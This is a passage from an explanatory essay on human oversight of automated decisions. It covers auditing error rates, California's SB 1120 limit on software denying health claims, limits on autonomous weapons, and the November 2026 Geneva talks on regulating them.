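If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

An auditor can also compare error rates between groups. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants in one district and 6 per cent in another. A loan officer who handles 20 files from each would see about one wrongful refusal from the second district and perhaps none from the first, which looks like chance. An auditor who checks 500 files from each would find about 10 in the first district and 30 in the second, and could investigate the difference.

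Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor misses a share $m$ of the wrong decisions and wrongly faults a share $b$ of the good ones, the share of decisions she faults is $o=q(1-m)+(1-q)b$. The true share of wrong decisions is therefore

$$q=\frac{o-b}{1-m-b}.$$

Suppose an auditor faults 6 per cent of a sample of decisions, and wrongly faults 2 per cent of the good ones. If she misses half the errors, about 8 per cent of the decisions are wrong, but if she misses 80 per cent of them, about 22 per cent are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) argues that one person's verdict on each output usually can't establish a system's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable that person is. A second auditor, or a panel that settles disputed cases, can help establish how often the first auditor makes each kind of mistake, at extra cost.

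Since audits come after the decisions, their main use is in showing the organisation which limit or threshold to change.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

California lets a health plan's software approve care but not "deny, delay, or modify" it on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added this restriction to section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse care as medically unnecessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

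This fits the conditions for substitution well. The patient has a claim to a person's judgement before the insurer refuses treatment, but hardly needs one before it agrees to pay. An unnecessary treatment could hurt her, but her doctor has already examined her and asked for it. The insurer mainly risks money, and it can limit its losses with caps and audits. The ban on delay also matters, because an insurer could otherwise let its program leave requests in a queue until patients gave up.

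The rule can give reviewers more time for each case. The nurse who has to finish 15 cases an hour needs about 67 hours for 1,000 requests. If a program approves 800 of them, she could spend the same 67 hours on the remaining 200, or 20 minutes each, which is close to the 22 minutes an override takes her. (The law would let her refuse requests only within her professional competence.) But SB 1120 doesn't require the insurer to keep paying for those hours, and if the insurer cut them by four-fifths, she would still have only four minutes a case.

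It also doesn't set a minimum time for a refusal. Cigna's doctors were licensed, so a rule that required only a licensed person would have allowed their refusals at 1.2 seconds each. Refusing claims without opening the files is much harder to reconcile with the duty to consider the patient's history. But a patient who gets a refusal letter can't tell whether the doctor opened her file, so enforcement depends on someone demanding the insurer's records.

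The sorting may also make refusal more routine. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests don't merit payment and the program holds back 45 of them. Only 5 per cent of all requests deserve refusal, but more than 22 per cent of the 200 in the nurse's queue do. She gets used to refusing, and she knows the program wouldn't approve any of the requests in front of her. The insurer could add some requests that the program would have approved, as DWP does with its control cases.

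SB 1120's ban covers only decisions about medical necessity. An insurer can still let software refuse a claim because the policy excludes the treatment or a form is missing. Federal law also keeps most state insurance rules from applying to plans that employers fund themselves.

### Authorising an attack or limiting a weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. A military could require a person to authorise every attack or limit what the weapon can attack.

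In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. According to NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, the restrictions would cover where, when and for how long the weapons operate, which types of target they strike, and the scale of force. Written as an action limit, this permits the weapon to strike a target $j$ only if

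$$\text{type}(j)\in T,\quad \text{position}(j)\in G,\quad t\leq t_{\text{end}},\quad n<N,$$

where $T$ is the list of target types, $G$ the permitted area, $t_{\text{end}}$ the time at which the weapon must stop, and $n$ the number of strikes it has already made.

A clock, a counter and a navigation system can enforce most of these limits regardless of the targeting program's output, as long as nobody jams them. A limit on target type is weaker because it usually depends on the targeting program itself. A limit to tanks, for example, holds only when the program correctly classifies an object as a tank or a tractor.

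If a warship detects ten missiles 20 kilometres away, approaching at 1,000 metres a second, its crew has 20 seconds to respond, or two seconds for each missile, which is too little time for much judgement. The ship's defences could fire automatically, but only for the next hour and only at objects approaching faster than 600 metres a second, more than twice an airliner's cruising speed. Radar can measure speed without recognising the object, and nobody owes a missile a human decision before destroying it.

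Suppose a drone searches a town for enemy fighters for six hours. No sensor measures whether a man is a fighter. He may be a farmer with a rifle, or a soldier trying to surrender, and nobody can undo the strike. A limit of 20 strikes guarantees that the drone makes no more than 20 wrongful ones. This benefits the rest of the town, but it doesn't justify killing any of the people the drone strikes.

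The argument from speed is easiest to accept for the ship, but the US military applies it more widely. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

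A person who has to approve automated decisions may have little time to consider each one. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. One officer approving them all over 24 hours would have had at most about 86 seconds for each. Many people must have shared the work, but at that pace, requiring a signature for each attack doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged whether it should go ahead.

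The legal argument for involving a person is that the laws of war require someone to judge the circumstances at the time of an attack. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a bus full of passengers stops beside a lawful target, an attack that was lawful a minute earlier may no longer be, and whoever set the limits that morning could not have known about the bus. Somebody must also answer for the result. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

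A defender of limits could reply that nobody judges each moment of an ordinary attack either, since a commander can't call back a missile after firing it. The ICRC's answer, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports, is that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, while a bullet's path is predictable. On that view, limits and judgement work together. A commander can judge nearly everything a weapon might do in five minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not in six hours over a town, where someone would have to judge the later attacks as they arise.

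The moral argument doesn't depend on prediction. Hinds objects to an algorithm determining who lives and dies, and says that better technology can't fix this. The refused applicant has the same complaint, but here a life is at stake. Anyone who accepts the objection will reject the drone in the town even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, while a person who cares only about the number of civilian deaths will want to see the error rates first.

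### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy doesn't settle which attacks need a person. The Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators of these weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level suits every situation. The directive therefore permits the ship's defences and doesn't clearly forbid the drone.

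Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). This resembles Green's proposal for approving a program before it decides any cases. Such approval can keep a badly tested weapon out of service, but officials who give it in advance can't know about the bus.

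In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senators want to put the human judgement requirement into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that their bill doesn't detail what that judgement would look like.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

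Most governments want binding international rules. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports, also from The Guardian, that more than 100 states pressed for new law at the UN talks in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree on a treaty within a year. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one.

Russia led the opposition to binding rules, which the United States and Israel also rejected. By the same account, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a voluntary agreement, and some delegates thought the existing laws of war were enough. Germany's foreign ministry, however, said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might accept something weaker, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Germany would ban weapons that are entirely outside human control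 and regulate the others. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that even in the joint appeal they renewed in August, the UN and the ICRC did not ask for a blanket ban, though they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line".

The talks ended on 21 November 2026 with the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons giving themselves two more years to work out an instrument, which may or may not be binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines.

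According to RBC-Ukraine, the text they will work from no longer requires a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike, because the American and Russian delegations removed that requirement in September. HeadTopics reported that the text adopted that month also lacked provisions on predictability and reliability. Without those provisions, a commander would find it hard to know whether limits on area and time make one judgement at launch enough.

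The convention works by consensus, so any one state could block a treaty again in 2028. After similar talks failed in 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) suggested negotiating outside the convention, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A willing majority could finish such a treaty sooner, but it would bind Russia, Israel and the United States only if they joined.
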